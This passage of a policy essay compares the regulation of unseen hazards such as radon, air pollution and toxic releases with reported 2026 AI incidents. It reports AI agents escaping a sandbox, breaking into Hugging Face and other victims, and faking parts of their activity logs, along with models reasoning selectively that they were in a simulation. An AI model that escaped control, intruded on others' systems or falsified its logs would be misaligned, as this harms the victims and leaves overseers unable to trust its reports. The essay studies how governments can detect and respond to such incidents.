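A government can test houses for radon without an industry's cooperation, but it cannot search OpenAI's records of what the company's agents did. An organisation might notice an agent's attack, but the two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that the company refused to answer, according to Nolan.

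Governments may depend on the developer to explain an incident as well as to report it. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than to failures of training, because Claude had written that it believed it was in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded in September that the models had reasoned selectively and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. An official who read only the first account might have concluded that companies needed better network settings. The second account also suggests a need for rules about how companies train and test their models. Anthropic published the correction, but no outsider had the records needed to make it sooner.

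Outside investigators had limited access too. OpenAI allowed the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face incident, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although staff had seen warning signs in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

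Information about AI incidents also comes from sources other than developers. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, and volunteers traced the activity on the wiki. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its own testing of Claude on August 4. A government with its own testers can therefore learn some things first-hand, though only about the models that companies let it test.

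This dependence also makes companies hard to compare. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents. A company that never searched would have had none to report and might have looked safer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made this point in July about developers that had disclosed nothing. Meta later published incidents of its own.

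### Rules that came before the incidents

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. According to Nolan, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Commission, generally within 15 days and within two days in the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when.

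The EU has also hesitated. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Technical standards were not ready, and businesses had complained about the burden. Many of these uses affect identifiable people, so the proposal is hard to attribute to intangibility.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December and a final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. China has required providers of public AI services to follow rules on content and security since 2023, and to label AI-generated material since September 2025.

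American officials also intervened in the release of particular models before any harm from those models had been reported. In June 2026, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), the government let Anthropic release its Mythos model only to some companies and asked OpenAI to delay releases. The entry on Mythos reports no sign that the model had caused harm. If the press reports are right, officials acted on the models' capabilities, which they must have learned about from tests.

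### What California asked companies to report

The clearest effect of intangibility is in the wording of SB 53. The law requires developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or injury;
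- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that does not require actual harm. If a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's systems but nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it to the state.

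In August, a state emergency official told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. To apply the deception category, the state would have had to conclude that the agents' deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The category's other conditions were arguably met, since the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and the test was designed to measure hacking.

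According to the committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". They did so to address opponents' concerns, so the change is also evidence of industry influence. The lack of physical injury was an obvious place for opponents to draw the line. There was also a practical case for a high threshold, because an office that receives thousands of minor reports may miss an important one.

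Legislators could have drawn the line elsewhere, since California's data breach law applies even if nobody has misused the stolen data. New York's AI law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's AI law, 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. The shorter deadline is therefore of little use for incidents that do not qualify for reporting.

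Even incidents that qualify may remain invisible to the public. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain companies' incident reports through California's public records law. The state will instead publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027.

### What governments did afterwards

Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. According to Information Age, the breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law, which it plans to introduce in 2027. The harm was slight and invisible, but the victim was a well-known public service and the government had a foreign company to blame.

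California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Such investigations may discourage companies from disclosing incidents if they expect a subpoena to follow.

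Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
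- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

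Of the three proposals, placing evaluators inside companies would most directly reduce the government's dependence on developers, because officials would no longer have to wait for a developer's email. None of the three is law.

It is too early to call the government's response slow. Congress took 15 to 28 months to change the law after Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez spill and Love Canal. By early December 2026, only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The public also learned of the incidents piecemeal, rather than all at once as with a focusing event.

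China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control. The American incidents may have influenced this, but China was already regulating AI and had other reasons to continue.

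### Do named victims speed things up?

Chatbots' alleged harm to children is a more tangible AI hazard, because the victims have names and faces. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Sixteen days later, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. On October 13, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring safeguards for such chatbots.

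Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which addresses a largely hypothetical catastrophe, two weeks before he signed the chatbot law, which addresses a harm with known victims. The same legislature passed both in the same session. The chatbot law lets people who have been harmed sue the company, whereas SB 53 relies on the state to impose penalties of up to $1 million. But Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots on October 13 because he thought it could amount to a ban on minors using them. In this case, known victims seem to have led to a stronger remedy, but not to much faster legislation.

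Some governments have acted within days when anyone could see the harm. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. But blocking a website is much easier than writing a law on how companies train models, and both countries already had strict rules on pornography.

### Other explanations for delay

Surveys of local American policymakers suggest that politicians may lack knowledge about AI more than willingness to regulate it. Sophia Hatz and colleagues ran the surveys in 2022 and 2023 and found that a majority supported government oversight of AI. Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys, after the release of ChatGPT but without any disaster. Many of the officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials do not write federal law, however, and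 in Congress low salience may matter too, since few senior staff expected AI to be a leading issue for voters in 2026.

The most direct evidence concerns lobbying. To address opposition, California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, as well as narrowing the reporting categories. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but Mission Local reports that the company has called for a stronger SB 53 since the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation.

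The effect of AI's expected benefits on regulation is hard to separate from the effect of lobbying, because companies cite those benefits when they lobby. StateScoop reports that Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 over fears that it would drive away talent and investment. He might have had those fears without any lobbying, since California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

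Rivalry with China does not explain all the reluctance to regulate AI, since China regulates AI despite being in the same race. The rivalry is a more plausible reason to resist limits on the speed of development than to resist incident reporting, which would do little to reduce a company's lead.

Conflict between the federal government and the states has probably mattered more than intangibility. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress who had opposed California's SB 1047, told Mission Local that he stood by his opposition because regulation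 was better left to the federal government. Similar disputes had held up laws on oil spills and data security.

Scientific uncertainty makes technical standards hard to write. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its model's selective reasoning, and a legislator cannot easily require companies to fix a fault that nobody understands. Hochul objected that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But uncertainty about an incident's cause is no reason to exempt companies from reporting it.

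Intangibility cannot explain why California and New York passed laws while Congress did not, because an AI model's behaviour is equally hard to see from Sacramento, Albany and Washington. Differences in institutions and party control are more plausible explanations. The committee's analysis also shows that opposition led to specific changes in SB 53. But in Congress, intangibility, lobbying, expected benefits, rivalry with China and uncertainty all favour delay, and no event in 2025 or 2026 changed only one of them, so their effects cannot be separated.

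### Should governments wait for stronger evidence?

The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 called its concerns "hypothetical". A harm can be hypothetical without being invisible, as with an explosion that has not happened yet. The incidents of 2026 showed that models could escape their developers' controls, but did not make such escapes easier for outsiders to see.

The case for waiting is that rules based on guesses may target the wrong danger. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and others pointed out that experts disagreed about which AI risks were serious, and argued that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and how to reduce them. A poorly designed rule could burden small companies and academic researchers without making anyone safer, and might be hard to repeal. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he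 similarly criticised it for regulating models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence is essential but argues that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are already happening and simple to measure than ones that are new or diffuse. Companies also control much of the information and can choose what to disclose. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. The paper therefore proposes that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

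A simple calculation supports their point about missing evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a company has had a serious incident, and that the company would report such an incident with probability *d*. If no report arrives, the probability of an incident falls to

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 50% and the company would report 90% of incidents, the absence of a report lowers that probability to about 9%. If the company would report only 20%, the probability is still about 44%. A lack of reported harm is therefore good evidence of safety only where companies look for incidents and must disclose them.

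The historical comparison is weaker because tobacco companies asked for more evidence when there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas in 2024 there was much less evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. An argument that treats every request for evidence as a stalling tactic could justify regulating anything. Some people who ask for evidence are stalling, but others don't know whether a rule would work.

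The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose more, and Li helped lead the group whose recommendations SB 53 seeks to implement. They disagree mainly about how much governments should require beyond disclosure while the science is unsettled. Casper and colleagues have the better case on reporting, because the costs are low and the incidents of 2026 revealed problems that few outsiders could have found. Their case is weaker for a rule like the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, which could keep a useful model off the market for months. Supporters of such a rule would need evidence that government tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Anthropic's own tests before release had not shown that its models might behave as they did.

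## What makes an unseen hazard easier to regulate?

Publishing measurements of an unseen hazard can lead governments to reduce it, especially when people complain publicly about what the measurements show. Explaining a hazard to householders can persuade more of them to test for it, but researchers have rarely checked whether householders then want stricter rules. A few accounts describe AI demonstrations that alarmed officials, but researchers have run very few experiments on AI.

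These remedies work in different ways. Instruments produce new information, while public registers give outsiders information that companies already had. Letters, maps and demonstrations draw attention to a known hazard. Rules with fixed triggers make officials or companies act even if nobody is worried.

### Air monitors at embassies

People can see smog without knowing what it is. On November 27, 2011, Chinese newspapers and the national weather agency blamed dense fog for widespread flight delays. The real cause was extreme pollution, according to *From Fog to Smog* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2019). The government published a daily pollution index that left out PM2.5, the fine particles that had become the main pollutant in many cities.

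The US embassy in Beijing began posting hourly PM2.5 readings on Twitter in 2008, and the United States later installed more than 50 PM2.5 monitors around the world. In *US Embassy Air Quality Tweets Led to Global Health Benefits*, Jha and La Nauze (2022) used satellite data to compare changes in pollution between cities that got a monitor and cities that did not. They estimated that the monitors reduced PM2.5 by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic metre. Governments could not have produced this result by misreporting, because the pollution figures came from satellites.

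Hasan and Myllyvirta's *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* reports on a sample of 466 cities, 50 of which had air-quality monitors. The fall in deaths was worth about $127 million a year in the median city. The State Department also saved on the extra pay it gives diplomats for living in polluted places. A monitor cost about $9,700 a year and saved the median embassy about $34,000.

However, the State Department did not choose the cities at random. If it favoured places where concern about pollution was already growing, some governments might have cleaned the air anyway. The study also measured pollution rather than official decisions. Burke, a researcher whom Schoenberger quotes in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, presumes that greater awareness prompted local officials to act.

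In June 2012, a Chinese deputy environment minister asked American diplomats to stop publishing their air-quality readings. Yet in 2013 the government launched its own nationwide monitoring programme. Hasan and Myllyvirta connect the change to a 2010 embassy tweet that called Beijing's air "Crazy Bad", a label the programmers had written as a joke. But the 2008 Olympics and celebrities' posts had also raised concern, so the embassy was one of several influences.

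A government can also stop publishing data. In March 2025, the State Department stopped sharing the embassy readings, citing a lack of funds, and six countries lost all public access to air quality data. Achanta and Aung (2025) report in *Air quality indicators* that a journal withdrew its acceptance of their study of five Indian cities because the raw data were no longer public.

### Who controls the readings?

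Monitoring is less useful if officials can edit results that might embarrass them. Local officials in China used to collect pollution data and send it to the central government, which also expected them to meet pollution targets. Starting in 2012, automatic systems sent the readings directly. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

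The air would not suddenly get worse on the day a station switched, so a jump in the readings would suggest that officials had been under-reporting. Reported levels of PM10, which includes somewhat larger particles, rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of 99.5. The equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed and satellites detected no jump, so officials had apparently been reporting only about two-thirds of the true level. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reanalysed the data with different assumptions and reached the same conclusion.

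### Do people protect themselves or press for rules?

Barwick and colleagues used the fact that Chinese cities joined the monitoring programme in three waves to study how people responded to it. In simplified form, their model was

behaviour = *a* + *b* × pollution + *c* × (pollution × disclosure),

where disclosure is 1 after a city joins and 0 before. The coefficient *c* shows how much more strongly people respond to pollution once they can look it up. People began making fewer shopping trips when pollution was high, and purchases of air purifiers nearly doubled within a year. In Beijing, homes within three kilometres of a major polluter lost 9% of their value compared with homes farther away. Pollution also had a weaker effect on deaths.

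All of these are private responses, and the study does not show whether people who bought purifiers became more or less interested in stricter rules.

The strongest causal evidence about officials comes from *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), which reports an eight-month experiment in China. China publishes hourly emissions from more than 24,000 large industrial plants, so regulators already had the data they needed to punish violations. The researchers randomly assigned plants to groups that determined what volunteers did when a plant broke the limits: complain privately to the regulator or the company, complain on the social media platform Weibo, or do nothing.

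Public complaints reduced violations by more than 60%, while private complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by about 25%. Posts otherwise received fewer than one "like" or "share" on average. When the researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some posts, regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

The experiment separates knowledge of a hazard from public pressure to act on it. Regulators knew about the violations in every group, but they did more when other people could see the complaint. But the result concerns enforcement of existing limits, and officials who enforce a rule more strictly may not want to write a new one. Chinese officials also have strong reasons to prevent unrest, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

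*Empowering Environmental Governance with Satellite Data* (2025) describes a first attempt to find out what makes an unseen hazard easier to regulate. Researchers sent pollution alerts to influential users of X, formerly Twitter, in cities including Kolkata, Kigali and Guatemala City. People saw the alerts about 70,000 times in the first month, but the pilot has not yet shown any effect on air quality or regulation.

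### Pollution registers

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US Congress required factories to publish their toxic emissions every year through the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which began in 1988. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that the idea was for neighbours, customers and campaigners to put pressure on polluters, and for the government to spend less on enforcement.

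Reported emissions fell by 43% between 1988 and 1999. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, the TRI's apparent success encouraged governments to adopt many other disclosure rules. But emissions might have fallen without the TRI. Bui, an economist who studied oil refineries, concluded that disclosure may have helped but was not the only cause. Refineries had also reduced toxic emissions as a by-product of obeying ordinary limits on other pollutants.

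Total weight is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose a factory stops releasing 1,000 kilograms of a mild chemical and starts releasing 10 kilograms of one that is 1,000 times as toxic. Its total falls by 99%, but its emissions are ten times as dangerous. *Information Disclosure Policy* compared how American states used the TRI and found that their efforts to distribute the data reduced the weight of emissions but had little effect on health risks, while efforts to process the data did reduce those risks.

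People use the information in private decisions. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that when fossil fuel power plants and other industries joined the register in 1998, median house prices fell 2–3% in the affected areas. Studies of emissions and house prices do not show whether disclosure made voters or officials want stricter limits.

### Letters, maps and free radon tests

Radon trials are useful because researchers can count the tests people order. *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests* (Timmons and Lunn, 2023) describes a trial in which 3,500 randomly chosen households in high-radon areas of Ireland received letters offering free tests. Some received the standard letter from the national Environmental Protection Agency. Others received a shorter one that set a deadline, said that one in five homes had high levels, and said that the agency had reserved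 a test for them. Some of the shorter letters came in a redesigned envelope, with or without a map of radon risk in the county.

*Comparing Communication Methods to Increase Radon Knowledge and Home Testing* (Kim, Scheffer-Wentz and colleagues, 2023) compared brochures with a smartphone app containing the same information among 104 people in North Dakota. *FRESH* (Hahn, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) studied 515 homeowners in Kentucky. The treatment group received telephone advice and free tests for radon and tobacco smoke, and those with high radon also got a $600 voucher towards repairs. The control group could request free tests.

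| Trial | What people received | Step counted | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Standard letter | Ordered a test | 22% |
| Ireland | Shorter letter | Ordered a test | 33% |
| Ireland | Shorter letter, new envelope | Ordered a test | 30% |
| Ireland | Shorter letter, new envelope, map | Ordered a test | 26% |
| North Dakota | Brochures | Returned a test | 37% |
| North Dakota | App | Returned a test | 27% |
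| Kentucky, homes with high radon | Free tests on request | Reported fixing the home | 18% |
| Kentucky, homes with high radon | Free tests, advice and voucher | Reported fixing the home | 17% |

The shorter letter increased orders by about half, a large effect for such a cheap change, given how few homes people usually test. Adding the map may have reduced orders, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.077). People who received the map replied sooner (after a median of 7 days instead of 11), so the map would have looked like the best option if the trial had ended after two weeks.

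Maps had seemed more promising in an online experiment with 1,700 people. *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2022) found that the best interactive map made 72% more people willing to test than the map the Irish agency was using. A printed map is less convenient than an interactive one, but the response to the letters also suggests that people's stated willingness to test is a poor predictor of whether they will.

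A radon risk map may discourage some people from testing their homes. Slavik, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Do radon risk maps encourage residential testing behaviour?*, randomly assigned 2,000 people in British Columbia to see one of nine maps. ecancer reports that people in higher-risk areas became more likely to say they would test, whichever map they saw. In the lowest-risk areas, nonsmokers became slightly less likely to say they would.

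Low-risk areas can contain many homes with dangerous radon levels. If 20% of 100,000 homes in a high-risk area have too much radon, that is 20,000 homes. If only 3% of a million homes elsewhere do, that is 30,000. If a map leads everyone outside the high-risk area to believe their homes are safe, most of the dangerous homes could therefore go unnoticed.

More people ordered a test with the North Dakota app (69%) than with the brochures (54%). But only 39% of those who ordered one through the app returned it, compared with 68% of those who ordered one with the brochures. Kim and colleagues suggest that the brochures served as a physical reminder. With 52 people in each group, the trial was too small to establish which method leads to more completed tests.

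The help offered in Kentucky may still have been useful, even though both groups had equal repair rates. At the start, 85% of the treatment group tested their homes, compared with 37% of the control group. Control group members had to ask for a kit, so those who tested may have been more motivated. The treatment group therefore found more homes with high radon (59 against 33) and reported repairing more of them (10 against 6). These numbers are too small to show a benefit, and about 40% of participants did not complete the final survey. But the trial shows that most people who learn of high radon at home may not fix it, even with a voucher.

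Repairs require more than awareness of the hazard. Stanifer, Hoover and colleagues gave digital detectors to 60 Kentucky homeowners (*Citizen Science Approach to Home Radon Testing, Environmental Health Literacy and Efficacy*, 2022). Their knowledge of radon increased, but they did not become more confident that repairs would reduce the threat or that they could hire someone to do the work. The study had no control group.

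None of these trials measured support for regulation. Someone who tests for radon and finds little has no new reason to campaign for a stricter building code. The Irish experiment in which people divided an imaginary government budget came closer to testing public demand, but even there a few words had only a modest effect.

### Do AI demonstrations change officials' minds?

Demonstrations can give officials direct experience of AI risks that they would otherwise only read about. In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than the company recommended for police work.

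Several of the 28 wrote to Amazon for an explanation. One of them, Representative Jimmy Gomez, brought up his false match at a congressional hearing the following year. The demonstration got his attention, but he may already have doubted the technology, and Congress passed no general law on facial recognition.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is a more promising example. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that fake images of the president and his dog, cloned voices and a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to Biden's concern. Bloomberg later reported that a biosecurity expert had taken a box of test tubes to a White House briefing that year to show that a chatbot could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The order included measures on synthetic DNA. These accounts suggest that demonstrations can worry powerful people,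 but the White House was also hearing from companies, researchers and Congress, so it is hard to say what the order would have contained without the demonstrations.

The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran one of the few experiments with lawmakers. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and others did neither. Stories and expert information both made legislators more likely to click on links or register for an online event, by about the same amount. The experiment is good evidence about what gets legislators' attention, but the researchers did not measure whether any legislator changed position on a bill.

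Published tests of AI systems have changed what companies do. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that three companies' software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 35% of cases, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group. These results show how companies responded to published faults, though, not whether officials would decide to regulate them.

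Test results may also have persuaded American officials to limit the release of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026, but public reports do not show which results officials saw or whether they had opposed such restrictions before.

There is less evidence that incident databases help. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and a similar monitor run by the OECD collect cases mainly from news reports. Legislators can use them to find examples, but they omit incidents known only to the developer. No study seems to show that either database changed an official's position. In China, regulators had complete data and still needed public pressure to use them, so even a much better database might achieve little by itself.

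### Can vivid images misdirect regulation?

A film about hacking led to one of the first American policies on computer security. In June 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts that Reagan asked his top general whether this could happen, and the general reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

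The directive gave the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, a leading role in protecting computers well beyond the armed forces. Many members of Congress thought this gave it too much power over civilian information, and in 1987 they passed a law that moved responsibility for most civilian government systems to a standards agency. The film made the president want a remedy, but the choice of remedy came from security officials who were ready to write one. The directive also fits Lawson's objection that comparing hacking to war gives the military too large a role.

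Plastic straws are a simpler case of the same problem. Millions of people watched a 2015 video of rescuers pulling a straw from a sea turtle's nose, and Seattle and other cities later banned plastic straws. In 2018, the Associated Press reported an estimate that straws made up about 2,000 of the nearly 9 million tons of plastic waste that reach the sea each year, or roughly 0.02%. Some disabled people need plastic straws to drink. Supporters could reply that the bans cost little and led people to think about larger sources of waste, but that is a reason to judge the bans by their later effects rather than by the video.

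Demonstrations of AI could distort priorities in a similar way. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal played a recording of an AI imitating his voice. Playing a cloned voice takes a few seconds, but showing senators how Anthropic's models reasoned selectively about whether their targets were real would be much harder. Legislators who rely on demonstrations may therefore give too much attention to whatever is easiest to show. They could guard against this by asking for an estimate of how common and how harmful the problem is before deciding on a rule.

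### Rules that do not depend on alarm

Some rules can work when nobody is worried, although it often takes a disaster to get them adopted.

An unseen hazard is easier to regulate when the threshold for acting is set in advance, because officials don't have to argue about each episode. Under a 2013 plan, Beijing had to issue a red alert, which closed schools and kept half of private cars off the road, when officials forecast more than three days of heavy pollution. They issued the first one in December 2015. But officials can avoid triggering an alert by forecasting a shorter episode, or they can change the threshold. Beijing raised its threshold in February 2016, so the same forecast might no longer trigger a red alert.

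A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. That number is easy to check before any harm occurs, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations.

A standing agency can block a hazard before the public is alarmed about it. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, though there was no public alarm about the drug at the time. By late 1961, doctors had linked it to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, few of them American. Kelsey could refuse because a 1938 law required companies to show that new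 drugs were safe. Congress had passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people.

A specialist agency can also miss a hazard or become too close to the industry it regulates, so its reliability depends on its evidence and its independence. In 1995, the FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that its slow release might reduce abuse, though no clinical trial had shown this. The official who oversaw the review later went to work for the manufacturer.

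**Mandatory reporting.** Large American power plants must report their greenhouse gas emissions, while smaller emitters are exempt. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* describes research finding that companies reduced emission rates at plants that had to report, but that their rates rose by 25–60% at plants below the cutoff. Applying the threshold to a company's total emissions would make this avoidance harder. Laws on cyber attacks and AI incidents face a similar problem when they exempt some companies or events, because a company may have reason to keep an incident exempt.

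Workers who inhaled asbestos could sue its manufacturers decades later, especially after an American appeals court upheld a worker's claim in 1973. Those with mesothelioma, a rare cancer, had an unusual advantage because asbestos causes most cases of it. The cause of a common disease such as lung cancer is much harder to prove. Courts usually require a probability above 50% that the exposure caused the disease, and modest exposure to something like radon falls far short of that. If only one victim in 20 can win a case, a company that pays for that victim's full losses bears only about 5% of the harm. A company can also run out of money to pay claims. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it.

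Insurers have a reason to prevent harm that their customers might ignore. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which helped owners find weaknesses before an explosion. But insurers may refuse to cover a hazard if they have too little experience to set a price. In 1957, they would provide only $60 million of liability cover for each nuclear reactor, so Congress added up to $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total. This let companies build reactors, but it also freed them from paying for damage above the cap.

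Insurers may react to AI in the same way. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, began offering them wording that excludes harm from generative AI. Requiring AI companies to buy insurance would then achieve little unless an insurer was willing to sell it and had enough access to inspect the models.
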